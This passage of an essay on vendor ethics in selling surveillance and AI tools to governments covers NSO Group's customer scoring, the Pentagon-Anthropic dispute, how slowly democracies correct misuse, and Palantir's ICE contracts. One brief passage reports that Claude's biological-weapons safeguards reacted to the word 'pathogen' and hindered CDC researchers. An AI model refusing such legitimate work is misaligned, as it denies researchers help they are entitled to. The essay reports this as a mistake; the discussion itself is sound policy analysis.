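The philosopher Leif Wenar wants governments to use such ratings as a public cut-off for buying oil. In *Blood Oil* (2016), he argues that a country's natural resources belong to its people, so a ruler may sell them only if the people could authorise the sale. They can't authorise it if they can't find out about it or protest safely, and Wenar regards oil sold under those conditions as stolen goods.

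The buyer needs a way to identify these rulers. In a version of the argument that the Carnegie Council published, the test is whether a country has Freedom House's worst rating, a 7, for either political rights or civil liberties. By that test, oil companies were shipping more than 600 million stolen barrels into the United States each year, or 12.7 percent of its oil imports. The proposed law would make such purchases illegal.

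An obvious objection is that China would buy the oil instead. According to War on the Rocks, Wenar proposes that the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods and hold the money in trust for the people whose oil China had bought. This is an ingenious reply to the replaceability argument, but only a government can use it, because a software vendor can't tax its rivals' customers.

Sceptics also doubt that a boycott would do much good. Wenar's *Clean Trade in Natural Resources* connects resource wealth with authoritarian rule, corruption, civil war and economic instability. The sceptics think weak institutions may explain both a country's dependence on oil and its bad government, in which case ending the trade might change little. Their doubt weakens Wenar's practical case more than his moral one, since buying stolen goods is wrong even if refusing them would not stop the theft.

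Another objection is that Freedom House has long relied heavily on US government grants. Governments that stood to lose billions of dollars would also have a strong incentive to dispute its scores or lobby for better ones.

A vendor could adopt a public rule based on another organisation's scores, which its sales director could not adjust for a favoured customer. Wenar's moral argument is harder to apply because the vendor owns the software it sells, so nothing has been stolen. The vendor needs a reason based on harm or complicity instead. Wenar's cut-off is also too lenient for spyware. He chose the worst rating because he wanted cases in which the people could not possibly have consented, but many governments with a 3 or a 4 would misuse a phone interception tool.

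### What a stricter cut-off costs

Suppose 100 government agencies apply for a surveillance product, and 15 of them would misuse it. The vendor refuses every agency in a country that scores below a certain level. This rule excludes 12 of the 15 misusers and also 20 of the 85 agencies that would have used the product properly. Only 12 of the 32 refusals, or 37.5 percent, are correct. The vendor accepts 68 customers, and 3 of them misuse the product.

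The vendor can move the cut-off up or down. The numbers in the table are invented, but any imperfect score will involve a similar trade-off.

| Cut-off | Misusers refused (of 15) | Proper users refused (of 85) | Refusals that are correct | Misusers among accepted customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6 | 4 | 60% | 9 of 90 |
| Middle | 12 | 20 | 37.5% | 3 of 68 |
| Strict | 14 | 45 | 24% | 1 of 41 |

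Moving from the lenient cut-off to the middle one stops six more misusers and turns away 16 more proper users, or fewer than three for each misuser stopped. Moving from the middle cut-off to the strict one stops only two more misusers and turns away 25 more proper users, or 12.5 for each misuser stopped. Whether the strict cut-off is justified depends on the product. It is easy to defend if a misuser would use the product to find and kill dissidents and a refused police force can still investigate crimes in other ways, but it would be absurd for scheduling software.

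The share of applicants that would misuse the product matters just as much. If only 2 in 100 would misuse it, the middle cut-off would on average exclude 1.6 of them and about 23 of the other 98, so roughly one refusal in fifteen would be correct. The review should therefore start with the product, because a country score that is tolerable for screening spyware customers would mostly exclude innocent applicants if the vendor applied it to payroll software.

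A vendor can do better by using the score to decide whom to investigate, much as American officials do when they vet foreign police units. Suppose it reviews the 32 agencies below the middle cut-off one by one. If the review clears 15 of the 20 proper users and two of the 12 misusers, the vendor refuses 15 agencies, ten of them misusers. It then has five misusers among 85 customers instead of three among 68, so it accepts some additional abuse to serve 15 more proper users.

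In practice, no vendor can fill in a table like this one. Vendors may eventually learn from news reports that they should have refused a customer, but they never learn how an agency they turned away would have behaved.

### NSO Group's scored system

NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus phone spyware, has used a scoring system to assess government customers since 2020. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) explains how the system works. Staff combine nine outside indices, including Freedom House's and the Economist's Democracy Index, into a country score from 1 to 100. They also grade the proposed deal from A to D, based on the product, the type of agency, the territory it could cover and the length of the licence. The score and the grade determine whether the deal counts as low, moderate or elevated risk, or whether NSO refuses to discuss it. NSO refuses countries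 that score below 25, a minimum it raised from 20 in 2021. It also keeps a list of 58 countries with which it will not do business, but does not name them.

Besides scoring the country, NSO examines local surveillance law, interviews the agency and, for riskier deals, hires investigators to search the local press. It may then sell a more limited system or require audits. This process closely resembles what the State Department recommends. But without the weights or the resulting scores, outsiders can't tell whether the minimum score of 25 is demanding or very low.

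The people who make the final decisions are less reassuring. The chief executive, the head of the client business and the general counsel review every deal as a committee. A board committee can veto the riskier ones, but in 2023 its five members included the same chief executive and general counsel, and only one independent director.

NSO reported that from 2021 it rejected about 10 percent of new opportunities over human rights concerns, worth roughly 35 percent of the value of the deals under consideration. If the two figures cover the same applications, the average rejected deal was nearly five times as large as the average one that passed. NSO deserves some credit, because the figures suggest it turned down some of its most lucrative prospects.

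From 2021 to 2023, NSO opened 19 investigations into possible misuse by its approved customers. It suspended or dropped six of them as a result, losing $57 million in revenue. NSO reported having 56 customers in 31 countries. If that count excludes the six, NSO suspended or dropped about one in ten of its customers after approving them, although some of the six may have signed before the scored system began.

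The six also include only the customers that NSO caught. The company does not see whom its customers target, and it can inspect the system's audit log only with the customer's permission. Most of the allegations it received came from journalists and human rights groups. NSO has a kill switch that remotely disables a customer's whole system, so it can act quickly once somebody else discovers the abuse.

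A country cut-off can do little to prevent abuse, as Poland shows. Freedom House rated Poland Free throughout the years in which its agencies used NSO's Pegasus spyware, so any cut-off lenient enough to keep NSO in business would have allowed sales to Poland. In 2024 the prosecutor general told parliament that the agencies had targeted 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many may have been genuine suspects, but one was a senator who ran the main opposition party's election campaign in 2019.

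The evidence from Serbia is more damaging to NSO's improved system because it is more recent. In February 2025 Amnesty International found that somebody had used Pegasus to target two Serbian journalists. According to The Record, this was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented such targeting of Serbian civil society. NSO does not confirm who its customers are, but it says only agencies it has vetted can use Pegasus. If Amnesty is right, either an agency passed the vetting and targeted journalists, or NSO has lost control of its product.

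In the best-known case, reporters and researchers have linked NSO's technology to the 2018 killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, though NSO denies the link. The case shows why NSO needed better vetting, but it doesn't show whether the scored system NSO later introduced works, because the killing happened before the company adopted its human rights policy.

NSO's own conduct is in question too. In May 2025 a US jury ordered it to pay WhatsApp more than $167 million for hacking the app's users, a verdict Amnesty International welcomed in *Global* (2025). The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of doing so anyway and said it would ask the court to hold the company in contempt, according to Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026). If the accusation is true, NSO is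 badly placed to demand that governments honor a contract.

NSO argues that the public hears about abuses but not successes, because police and intelligence services keep those secret. Its 2023 report quotes an unnamed Western European client who says that Pegasus helped to free hostages. The argument is reasonable up to a point, and refusing such a client would have done harm. But it also makes NSO's figures on refusals and misuse more important, because outsiders have little other evidence.

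NSO published its newest transparency report in January 2026, while it was trying to enter the American market. Panagiotopoulos's *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (2026) describes how the company had recently made David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, its chairman. The transparency report promises to respect human rights but leaves out how many customers NSO rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims amid its push to enter* (2026). That same month, NSO told investors that governance and oversight were the way to address the risks. But it answered none of the due diligence questions that would have let them judge its governance and oversight, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group did not respond to investor guide on high-risk technologies* (2026).

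According to the 2023 figures, NSO had refused about a tenth of its applicants and later cut off about a tenth of its customers, which is close to the lenient row of the table. Nobody outside the company can make even this rough comparison for the years since.

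## How far to trust democracies to correct misuse

Some elected governments will misuse a vendor's product, even if the vendor assesses its customers carefully. Many people think the vendor should accept this and leave it to democracy to correct the misuse. Chef's chief executive held this view until a few days of protest changed his mind.

People who think vendors should defer to elected governments usually combine three claims: that these governments have the right to decide how to use force and surveillance, that they know more about threats and operations than a software company does, and that voters, courts and reporters will correct their mistakes. Each claim needs its own defence, because a government may have the right to make a decision it is badly informed about, and even a well-informed government may make a mistake that lasts for decades.

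### The right to decide

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, led its negotiations with Anthropic and warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war*). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. The department still wouldn't accept a ban on these uses, presumably because doing so would concede that a supplier may set the limits.

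Sam Altman of OpenAI largely agrees with the Pentagon about who should decide. In answers collected in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, he wrote that unelected leaders of private companies should not have as much power as an elected government. TechCrunch's *No one has a good plan for how AI companies should work* quotes him saying he "very deeply" believes in the democratic process.

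Jeremy Waldron's *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) starts from the fact that people disagree about rights in good faith, and keep disagreeing however long they argue. Somebody still has to settle the question for everyone. Voting in an elected legislature gives each citizen's opinion roughly equal weight, while leaving the decision to nine judges makes their opinions count for far more than anyone else's. Waldron was writing about judges, but the argument applies more strongly to software executives, since judges at least have to hear both sides and publish their reasons. Thomas Christiano adds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people who override a democratic decision because they think it is wrong treat their own judgment as superior to their fellow citizens'.

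The usual reply is that a company that declines to sell to the government is not governing. A legislature may decide that the army should have a weapon, but that does not oblige any particular company to make it. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, calls Anthropic's refusal "fully within its rights as a private business", although it also thinks the Pentagon had some legitimate concerns.

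A few companies can come close to vetoing a lawful policy by refusing to sell to a government, as drug manufacturers did with the death penalty in South Carolina. In 2016 Pfizer barred the sale of its drugs for executions, as other manufacturers had already done. The many states that had lawfully enacted the death penalty remained free to choose other methods, and several did. But South Carolina could not get the drugs and executed nobody between 2011 and 2024. It resumed executions only after passing a law that hid its suppliers' names.

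A vendor with many rivals therefore prevents little harm by refusing, but it also takes little power away from voters. If its refusal would stop the government from acting, the vendor has a better reason to refuse, but Waldron's argument is harder to answer. The Pentagon had three other large AI suppliers, so Anthropic was much closer to the first case, though nobody outside knows how good the substitutes were.

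The timing of a vendor's refusal also matters. A defense official claimed that Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile, and that Amodei replied that officials could call and the company would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile-defense uses. If a general had to call a supplier during an attack, the supplier would be making a military decision. But if both sides write down a limit before signing, the government can buy elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, told the same newspaper that the Pentagon's solution was to cancel the contract.

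Waldron's argument also gives more support to a statute than to a contract clause. He defends decisions that elected representatives make after open debate and a vote. An appointed official who drafts contract terms has some democratic authority, because an elected president chose the official's superiors and Congress pays for the department. But a vendor would need a much stronger reason to resist if Congress debated and passed a law requiring AI companies to supply the military without restrictions.

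Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, predicts that if Silicon Valley takes away white-collar jobs and also refuses to help the military, left and right will agree to nationalise its technology (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). He may be right about what the public will tolerate, but this does not show that refusing is wrong. Karp also has a business interest, because Palantir builds Claude into its defence products and would have to rework them if the Pentagon banned Claude. His argument is more useful as practical advice to vendors that value their independence, who have a reason to refuse sparingly because a nationalised AI company could refuse the government nothing.

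### Nobody elected the vendor either

A vendor can also defend refusal by arguing that private power is a useful check on state power. Free societies already rely on unelected institutions such as newspapers, universities and unions as such checks. A government that needs thousands of people to cooperate is harder to misuse than one that needs only a few, because some of them will object. As governments use software to do the work of clerks and analysts, fewer officials will be in a position to object, so a supplier's objection may matter more.

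Critics reply that voters did not elect the vendor and cannot remove it. Writing about Palantir in *Power without accountability*, Moynihan argues that large technology contractors have become a political class of their own. He observes that Palantir's political positions consistently suit its business, since it profits more from a world with more weapons and less regulation.

Vendors that refuse the government may have commercial motives too. According to Pirate Wires, Michael suspected Anthropic of leaking the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win customers who disliked Trump. Even if he was right, the restrictions might still be good, just as a newspaper can expose a real scandal to sell copies. But the public has little way of telling whether a vendor refused on principle or for profit. A vendor makes this easier if it publishes its limits in advance and applies them even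 to governments it likes.

A vendor that agrees to everything can still have unaccountable power. Palantir supports American intelligence, policing, immigration, tax and health agencies, and Moynihan complains that it has gained power by serving the government. Voters did not directly choose that arrangement.

Altman doesn't defer to the government completely either. Semafor reports that he pledged not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thinks it violates the Constitution. If Congress legalised it and the courts upheld the law, keeping that pledge would mean putting his own reading of the Constitution above theirs. This seems reasonable, but it means that Altman, like Amodei, thinks a vendor may sometimes refuse what elected leaders have lawfully decided, although the two men disagree about how often.

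### What officials know and what vendors know

Officials have intelligence reports that vendors never see, and they understand how a commander will use a tool. The Republic reported that Michael gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space. An executive who writes a general ban on autonomous weapons may not have thought of this case. Michael also said the military was working out how much autonomy to allow at different levels of risk.

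Vendors have made mistakes because they didn't understand their customers' work. The Internet Governance Project describes how Claude's safeguards against biological weapons reacted to the word "pathogen" and hindered researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who have good reason to study pathogens.

But a vendor knows more about how its product fails. Amodei said that current AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons without putting troops and civilians at risk. He says in CBS News' *Full interview* that his company was the first to put its models on the government's classified cloud, which gave it some relevant experience. The Pentagon is the better judge of whether a missile defence has to act within 90 seconds, but engineers who have tested the model can better judge how often it will mistake a decoy for a warhead.

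The argument that a model is too unreliable supports only a temporary restriction. If tests showed that a later model made fewer mistakes than human operators, the vendor would have to drop the restriction or find another reason for it. The argument doesn't apply to mass surveillance, where the worry is that the software will work well.

Amodei justified the surveillance limit by saying that the law has not "caught up" with the technology. Phone records are an example. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers that one robbery suspect dialled. Tracking everyone's calls would then have taken an enormous staff, so most people were protected in practice and no judge had to consider the possibility. Decades later, government lawyers relied on the same ruling to justify collecting the call records of nearly the whole country, which voters and legislators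 had never openly decided to allow.

If nobody has decided a question, a vendor that sets a limit isn't overruling anyone. This defence lasts only until the legislature debates the technology and passes a law. Amodei seems to accept something like this, since he said that "for right now" AI companies are the ones who see the technology on the front line. A vendor that still objects once the law has passed must argue that the law is wrong, which is harder than arguing that existing law is outdated.

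### How long correction takes

Whether democracies correct their mistakes is partly a factual question. Three well-documented cases from Britain, Australia and the United States show how long correction can take.

Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's state-owned Post Office. It reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches for theft and false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with the system. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the accused had no access to such evidence. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009, but the prosecutions continued for years. In 2019 a group of 555 claimants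 won a settlement and a High Court judgment that Horizon had been unreliable. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024, a few months after a television drama about the scandal.

Fujitsu could have acted without waiting for any of this. One of its directors told the public inquiry in 2024 that the parties had known about bugs in Horizon from the start. A vendor that already knows about the harm can't excuse itself on the grounds that democratic institutions will eventually discover it.

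Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost the job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those with no income. The scheme then demanded repayment of the benefits. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this would be unlawful without new legislation. From 2017 tribunal members ruled against the method in individual cases, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had raised debts against more than 400,000 people.

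From October 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of whom Americans called, when, and for how long. A secret court began approving the programme in 2006, after hearing only the government's side. *USA Today* reported the collection that year, but the government did not confirm it. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked proof of the programme three months later. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law the government relied on did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year.

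The table gives the time since the first harm in brackets.

| Case | First harm | Public discovery | Halt | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post Office Horizon | About 2000 | May 2009 (9 years) | About 2015 (15 years) | Group settlement in December 2019 (nearly 20 years), most convictions quashed by 2024 |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | December 2016 (1.4 years) | November 2019 (4.3 years) | Refunds from July 2020 (5 years) |
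| US bulk phone records | October 2001 | June 2013 (11.7 years), with an unconfirmed report in 2006 | November 2015 (14.1 years) | None for most people |

After the public found out, Horizon prosecutions went on for about six years, Robodebt for three and the phone programme for two and a half. Correction came mostly through lawsuits, reporters and a leaker, and elections did little to help. The Post Office prosecuted branch managers under Labour, coalition and Conservative governments, the phone programme continued under both Bush and Obama, and the Australian government won an election in May 2019 while Robodebt was running.

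These cases are famous because correction took so long, so they probably make democracies look slower than they usually are. Correction came faster for the family separations that troubled Chef's employees. The US government announced its "zero tolerance" border policy in the spring of 2018. Recordings of crying children spread in June, and by the end of that month the president had signed an order against separating families and a judge had banned most separations. The checks that Crist had hoped for had partly worked more than a year before he gave up on them, although agents went on separating some families on narrower grounds. But these cases also leave out abuses that remain undiscovered, which would make democracies look worse.

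The phone programme also shows that a vendor may face few consequences for complicity. According to the 2006 *USA Today* report, the telephone company Qwest refused to hand over its records because it doubted that the request was legal, while its larger rivals cooperated. In 2008 Congress granted immunity from lawsuits to companies that had assisted the surveillance. Qwest's doubts look better founded now than they did then, but a company could not have relied on the courts to punish rivals that cooperated.

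### When the democracy itself is weakening

All of these corrections depended on courts, legislatures and a press that still functioned. In *democratic backsliding*, an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts and other checks. Researchers at V-Dem, a Swedish project that rates how democratic countries are, have studied how often countries recover from it.

In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) use an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. A decline counts as an episode of *autocratization* if the score drops by at least 0.01 in the first year and at least 0.10 in total. If a recovery of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the end of the decline, the decline and recovery together count as a turnaround, which they later renamed a *U-turn*. After Argentina's 1962 coup, for example, its score fell from 0.49 to 0.27, then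 rose to 0.51 by 1964. The five-year limit is arbitrary, as they admit, but it gives most countries time to hold at least one election.

In the published version, Nord and colleagues (2025) count 102 U-turns since 1900. They find that 52 percent of all autocratization episodes, and 73 percent of those in the last 30 years, become U-turns, and that 90 percent of U-turns restore or improve on the original level of democracy. These figures seem encouraging for a vendor that wants to rely on democracies to correct misuse.

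The figures are less encouraging than they look, partly because they leave out declines that are still going on. In the 2024 draft, 32 of the 46 finished episodes since the mid-1990s were turnarounds, or 70 percent, but another 40 episodes had not finished. In the worst case, if none of those 40 turned around, the rate would fall to 37 percent. The figures also include dictatorships that became harsher and then relaxed again, and a vendor can learn little about its democratic customers from those cases.

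*U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (Nord and Lindberg, 2025) looks only at declines that began in democracies. More than half of democracies have avoided backsliding since 1994, but once backsliding starts, democracy breaks down in roughly 80 percent of cases. Since 1994, 42 percent of the affected democracies have rebounded after breaking down.

These findings are consistent with a high rate of U-turns because most recoveries come after democracy has collapsed. In the 2024 draft, 44 turnarounds began in democracies, and in 39 of them the country became an autocracy before it recovered. A vendor that sold software to one of these 39 governments while it was democratic would have had an autocratic customer for a time. The average turnaround came about five years after the decline began. In five years, the hypothetical detention tool described earlier would wrongly detain 1,200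 people, even if the country later recovered.

Democracies that recover from authoritarian rule may not stay democratic. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Before 1994, about 82 percent of these countries kept their restored level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90 percent have failed to do so, and the only two that lasted, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The samples are small, but the explanation is plausible. Loyalists of the authoritarian government keep their posts, and new leaders often hold on to the powers they inherit. This should worry vendors, because reformers who inherit a surveillance system may keep that too.

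In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg named the United States as a recent example of a democracy that had resisted breakdown. But in V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) report that the country's liberal democracy score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about its level in 1965. In a single year, the country dropped from 20th place to 51st out of 179, and it lost its classification as a liberal democracy.

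V-Dem's score for Congress's power to constrain the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. The experts now consider Congress unlikely to question or investigate illegal activity by the executive. The score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, though the experts reported that the government complied less with court rulings. V-Dem reassesses the election scores only in election years, so they did not change, and the ratings do not yet reflect the November 2026 midterms.

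These scores depend on expert opinion, and experts may share political views or react to the tone of news coverage. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline. Their study predates the events of 2025, and V-Dem also cites specific acts in its findings on the United States, such as the dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. Inspectors general audit agencies from inside, so a vendor that relies on democratic correction is partly relying on them.

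The scores for the courts are more encouraging. Nord and Lindberg report that a strong judiciary makes breakdown less likely, while legislatures can do very little once a decline has begun. American courts still rule against the government, as one did in Anthropic's case. A vendor selling to US agencies in 2026 therefore has some reason to expect judges to correct misuse, but much less reason to expect Congress to do so.

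Backsliding also weakens the claim that government has the right to decide. Waldron limits his argument to societies whose elections, legislatures and courts work reasonably well, and where most people take rights seriously. A government that ignores its courts can't use his argument to demand deference from its suppliers.

### When a vendor can rely on correction

If a vendor sells to a customer it has doubts about because it expects democracy to correct any misuse, it should be able to explain how that correction would happen. If it can't, it doesn't have to refuse, but it should judge the sale as though any misuse will continue for as long as the product works.

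Democracies can correct an agency's misuse only if somebody outside the agency can see what it is doing. Robodebt's victims received letters, and the press understood the problem within a year and a half. Nobody told the subjects of the phone programme about it, and almost 12 years passed before anyone proved that it existed.

The people harmed also need votes or *standing*, which is the right to bring a case in court. The branch managers were too few to swing an election, but they could sue. Secrecy can take this right away. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them. Four months later Snowden leaked an order addressed to the phone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could then show that the government had collected its records.

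The government must also be able to stop the harm before it grows large, or else reverse it afterward. Robodebt ran for 52 months. In that time, a system that wrongly cuts off 1,000 families' benefits a month would hurt 52,000 families, and the government could repay nearly all the money, though it couldn't undo the distress. A targeting system that wrongly kills two people a month would kill 104, and nobody could undo those deaths. A vendor can therefore tolerate slow correction of the benefits system but not of the targeting system.

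Finally, the government has to obey its courts. Australia's welfare department lost case after case in a tribunal but kept doing what the tribunal had ruled against. It stopped only when it faced a Federal Court ruling, which it could not treat as applying to only one person.

Payroll software meets these conditions easily, since employees notice when their pay is wrong and can complain, sue and receive the arrears. The conditions are much harder to meet when the people at risk are foreigners, who cannot vote in the country that watches or bombs them and often have no standing in its courts. In Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*, Altman says he dislikes American surveillance of foreigners but respects the democratic process and does not think the decision is up to him. Waldron and Christiano defend majority rule because it gives equal weight to everyone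 who has to live with the result, but villagers in Yemen who have to live with the result of an American election have no vote in it.

Democracies do sometimes correct misuse that harms foreigners. The European Union's highest court struck down data-sharing arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, partly because of American surveillance, and the United States eventually created a special court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Europeans had the leverage of a large market, which most people under foreign surveillance lack. Reporters can also help. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon admitted the mistake within three weeks, following an investigation by *The New York Times*. That was far quicker than any correction in the table, although it could not undo the deaths.

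A government has a duty to defend its citizens, and some surveillance of foreigners is part of that. A vendor can reasonably help with it. But the vendor can't assume that voters will object if the surveillance goes too far, so it needs to examine the likely harm more carefully before it agrees.

Secret programmes fail the test of visibility unless somebody independent can examine them. A court and congressional committees did oversee the phone programme, as its defenders point out, but the court heard only the government's side, and legislators who knew about the programme could not discuss it in public. The public learned about it because a contractor broke the law and fled the country, and a vendor should not count on that happening again. Before selling into a secret programme, a vendor should ask which judge or inspector can examine how its product is actually used, and whether the government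 could dismiss that person for objecting.

Some tools can weaken the institutions that would correct their misuse. A government can use software to find protest organisers, read journalists' messages or remove opposition voters from the rolls. Nord and colleagues reported in 2026 that 73 percent of governments now moving away from democracy were increasing media censorship, and 68 percent were increasing repression of civil society. Surveillance software and general-purpose AI models make both cheaper. A government that successfully uses these tools in this way becomes less likely to lose an election or a lawsuit over it.

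The government's right to decide is also at its weakest here. Christiano argues that democratic decisions have authority because they treat citizens as equals, and that a majority loses this authority when it denies some citizens an equal say. Amodei similarly said that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values instead of defending them. Officials may know more than a vendor about which protesters are violent, but that doesn't make them impartial judges of their own opponents.

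Surveillance tools do not always keep a government in power. Poland's ruling party lost the 2023 election even though state agencies had used Pegasus on the opposition's campaign chief four years earlier. In Mauritius, voters removed a government in 2024 after a wiretapping scandal. These elections are good evidence that democracies can recover from political surveillance, but they would be a strange reason to supply the tools, because the vendor would be counting on the customer's misuse to fail. If the interior ministry in the earlier example asks for a list of protest organisers, the vendor should refuse even if the country has an excellent democracy score.

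## One contract, two verdicts: Palantir and US immigration enforcement

In 2026 Palantir and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued publicly about Palantir's work for ICE. Both appealed to the UN Guiding Principles and to Palantir's own human rights policy, and both treated obeying the law as a bare minimum. Palantir concluded that it should keep serving ICE, while EFF concluded that Palantir should stop.

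### From investigators to deportation officers

Palantir has supplied ICE since 2011. Its first customer there was Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch that pursues smugglers, traffickers and child abusers across borders. HSI manages its cases with Palantir's Investigative Case Management system (ICM). A separate branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), arrests, detains and deports migrants.

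In a letter to Amnesty International, Palantir (2020) said it had "purposefully declined" contracts with ERO and with the border agency CBP under the Trump administration because it feared serious human rights violations at the border and "disproportionate immigration enforcement" inside the country. Courtney Bowman, the company's director of privacy and civil liberties, added that HSI's closeness to ERO raised "legitimate and important questions for us about our complicity" in lawful activities.

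Even then, people disputed whether the boundary held. Privacy assessments by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, suggested that ERO officers used Palantir's software. Bowman said the assessments were wrong and that Palantir was trying to get them corrected. Amnesty International's *Palantir Technologies contracts raise human rights concerns before NYSE direct listing* called the company's claim inconsistent with other evidence.

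In April 2025, early in Trump's second term, ICE agreed to pay Palantir $30 million to build a system called ImmigrationOS. ICE's Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) funded it, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. Palantir had previously refused to work for ERO. New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, who oversees city pension funds that own Palantir shares, called the change a "stark reversal" in his *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026).

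Bowman also signed the company's letter to EFF of 6 March 2026. In it, Palantir (2026) describes the new work as "a continued commitment" and notes that negotiations began under President Biden, but it doesn't mention the 2020 refusal. Bowman doesn't explain the change. A defender could argue that the policy gained democratic authority when voters returned Trump to office in 2024 after he had promised mass deportations.

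The American Civil Liberties Union's *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026) reports that the current ICM contract has grown from $17 million when ICE signed it in 2022 to more than $145 million, including ImmigrationOS. Wired's later count for the years since 2022 is lower, at nearly $126 million. The *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026) from AFSC, a Quaker group that campaigns against the company, puts all ICE awards to Palantir since 2011 at more than $287 million. It also lists a February 2026 DHS purchasing agreement worth up to $1 billion, though spending may never reach that limit.

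Palantir earned $570 million from the US government in the last quarter of 2025, according to ARY News' *Palantir CEO defends surveillance tech as US government contracts boost sales*. By AFSC's count, fifteen years of work for ICE comes to about half that amount. Palantir could afford to lose ICE as a customer, but perhaps not the goodwill of the administration that controls the rest of its federal business.

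### Two accounts of the software

The two sides broadly agree about what ImmigrationOS does. It extends ICM to help officers choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country on their own or overstay visas, and manage the logistics of deportation. ICM already lets agents search records of people's schooling, relatives, jobs, phone calls and immigration history, including those of some US citizens.

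Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says the company integrates existing records and does not collect new ones, according to Working Immigrants' *Palantir’s immigration work* (2025). That may be true of Palantir, but its customer, ICE, wants to add a commercial broker's data to a Palantir system, as Cox reports in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (2026). Neither ICE nor Palantir would disclose how many people ImmigrationOS tracks or whether it has safeguards against mistaken identity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

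They disagree much more about ELITE, a phone app that ICE's deportation officers use. Bowman says it finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. The data also help officers check whether a court has halted someone's removal. Bowman denies that the app is meant to find places where many potential detainees live. DHS describes ELITE even more modestly, as a source of "normalized address data". *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) says this description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category of AI systems, for which federal policy requires more safeguards.

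ICE officers testified in Oregon that they used ELITE more broadly, to decide where to conduct sweeps. The app showed how many people in an area had an "immigration nexus", a term that Feng and Stanley say includes naturalized citizens. EFF also cites a leaked user guide for "Special Operations" with instructions for operators to turn off filters and display every target in a dataset.

Both accounts could be partly right. An officer can use the app to look for a named person's address, or use the same addresses on a map to look for a crowded block. Palantir describes what ELITE is for, while its critics describe what officers did with it. But the guide is also evidence against Palantir's account of the purpose, because the app was designed to let operators turn the filters off.

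EFF had also asked Palantir about reports that ICE was building a database of protesters. Palantir said it was not involved in any such effort and did not know of one. People who observed ICE operations have brought a proposed class action in Maine, and a redacted version of the suit became public in October 2026. They allege that an agent created profiles of six of them in ICM and labelled two people "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor" (McKay, 2026, *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database*). DHS calls the claim meritless and denies running a database of domestic terrorists. But in court the government argued that these were isolated incidents that DHS policy forbids.

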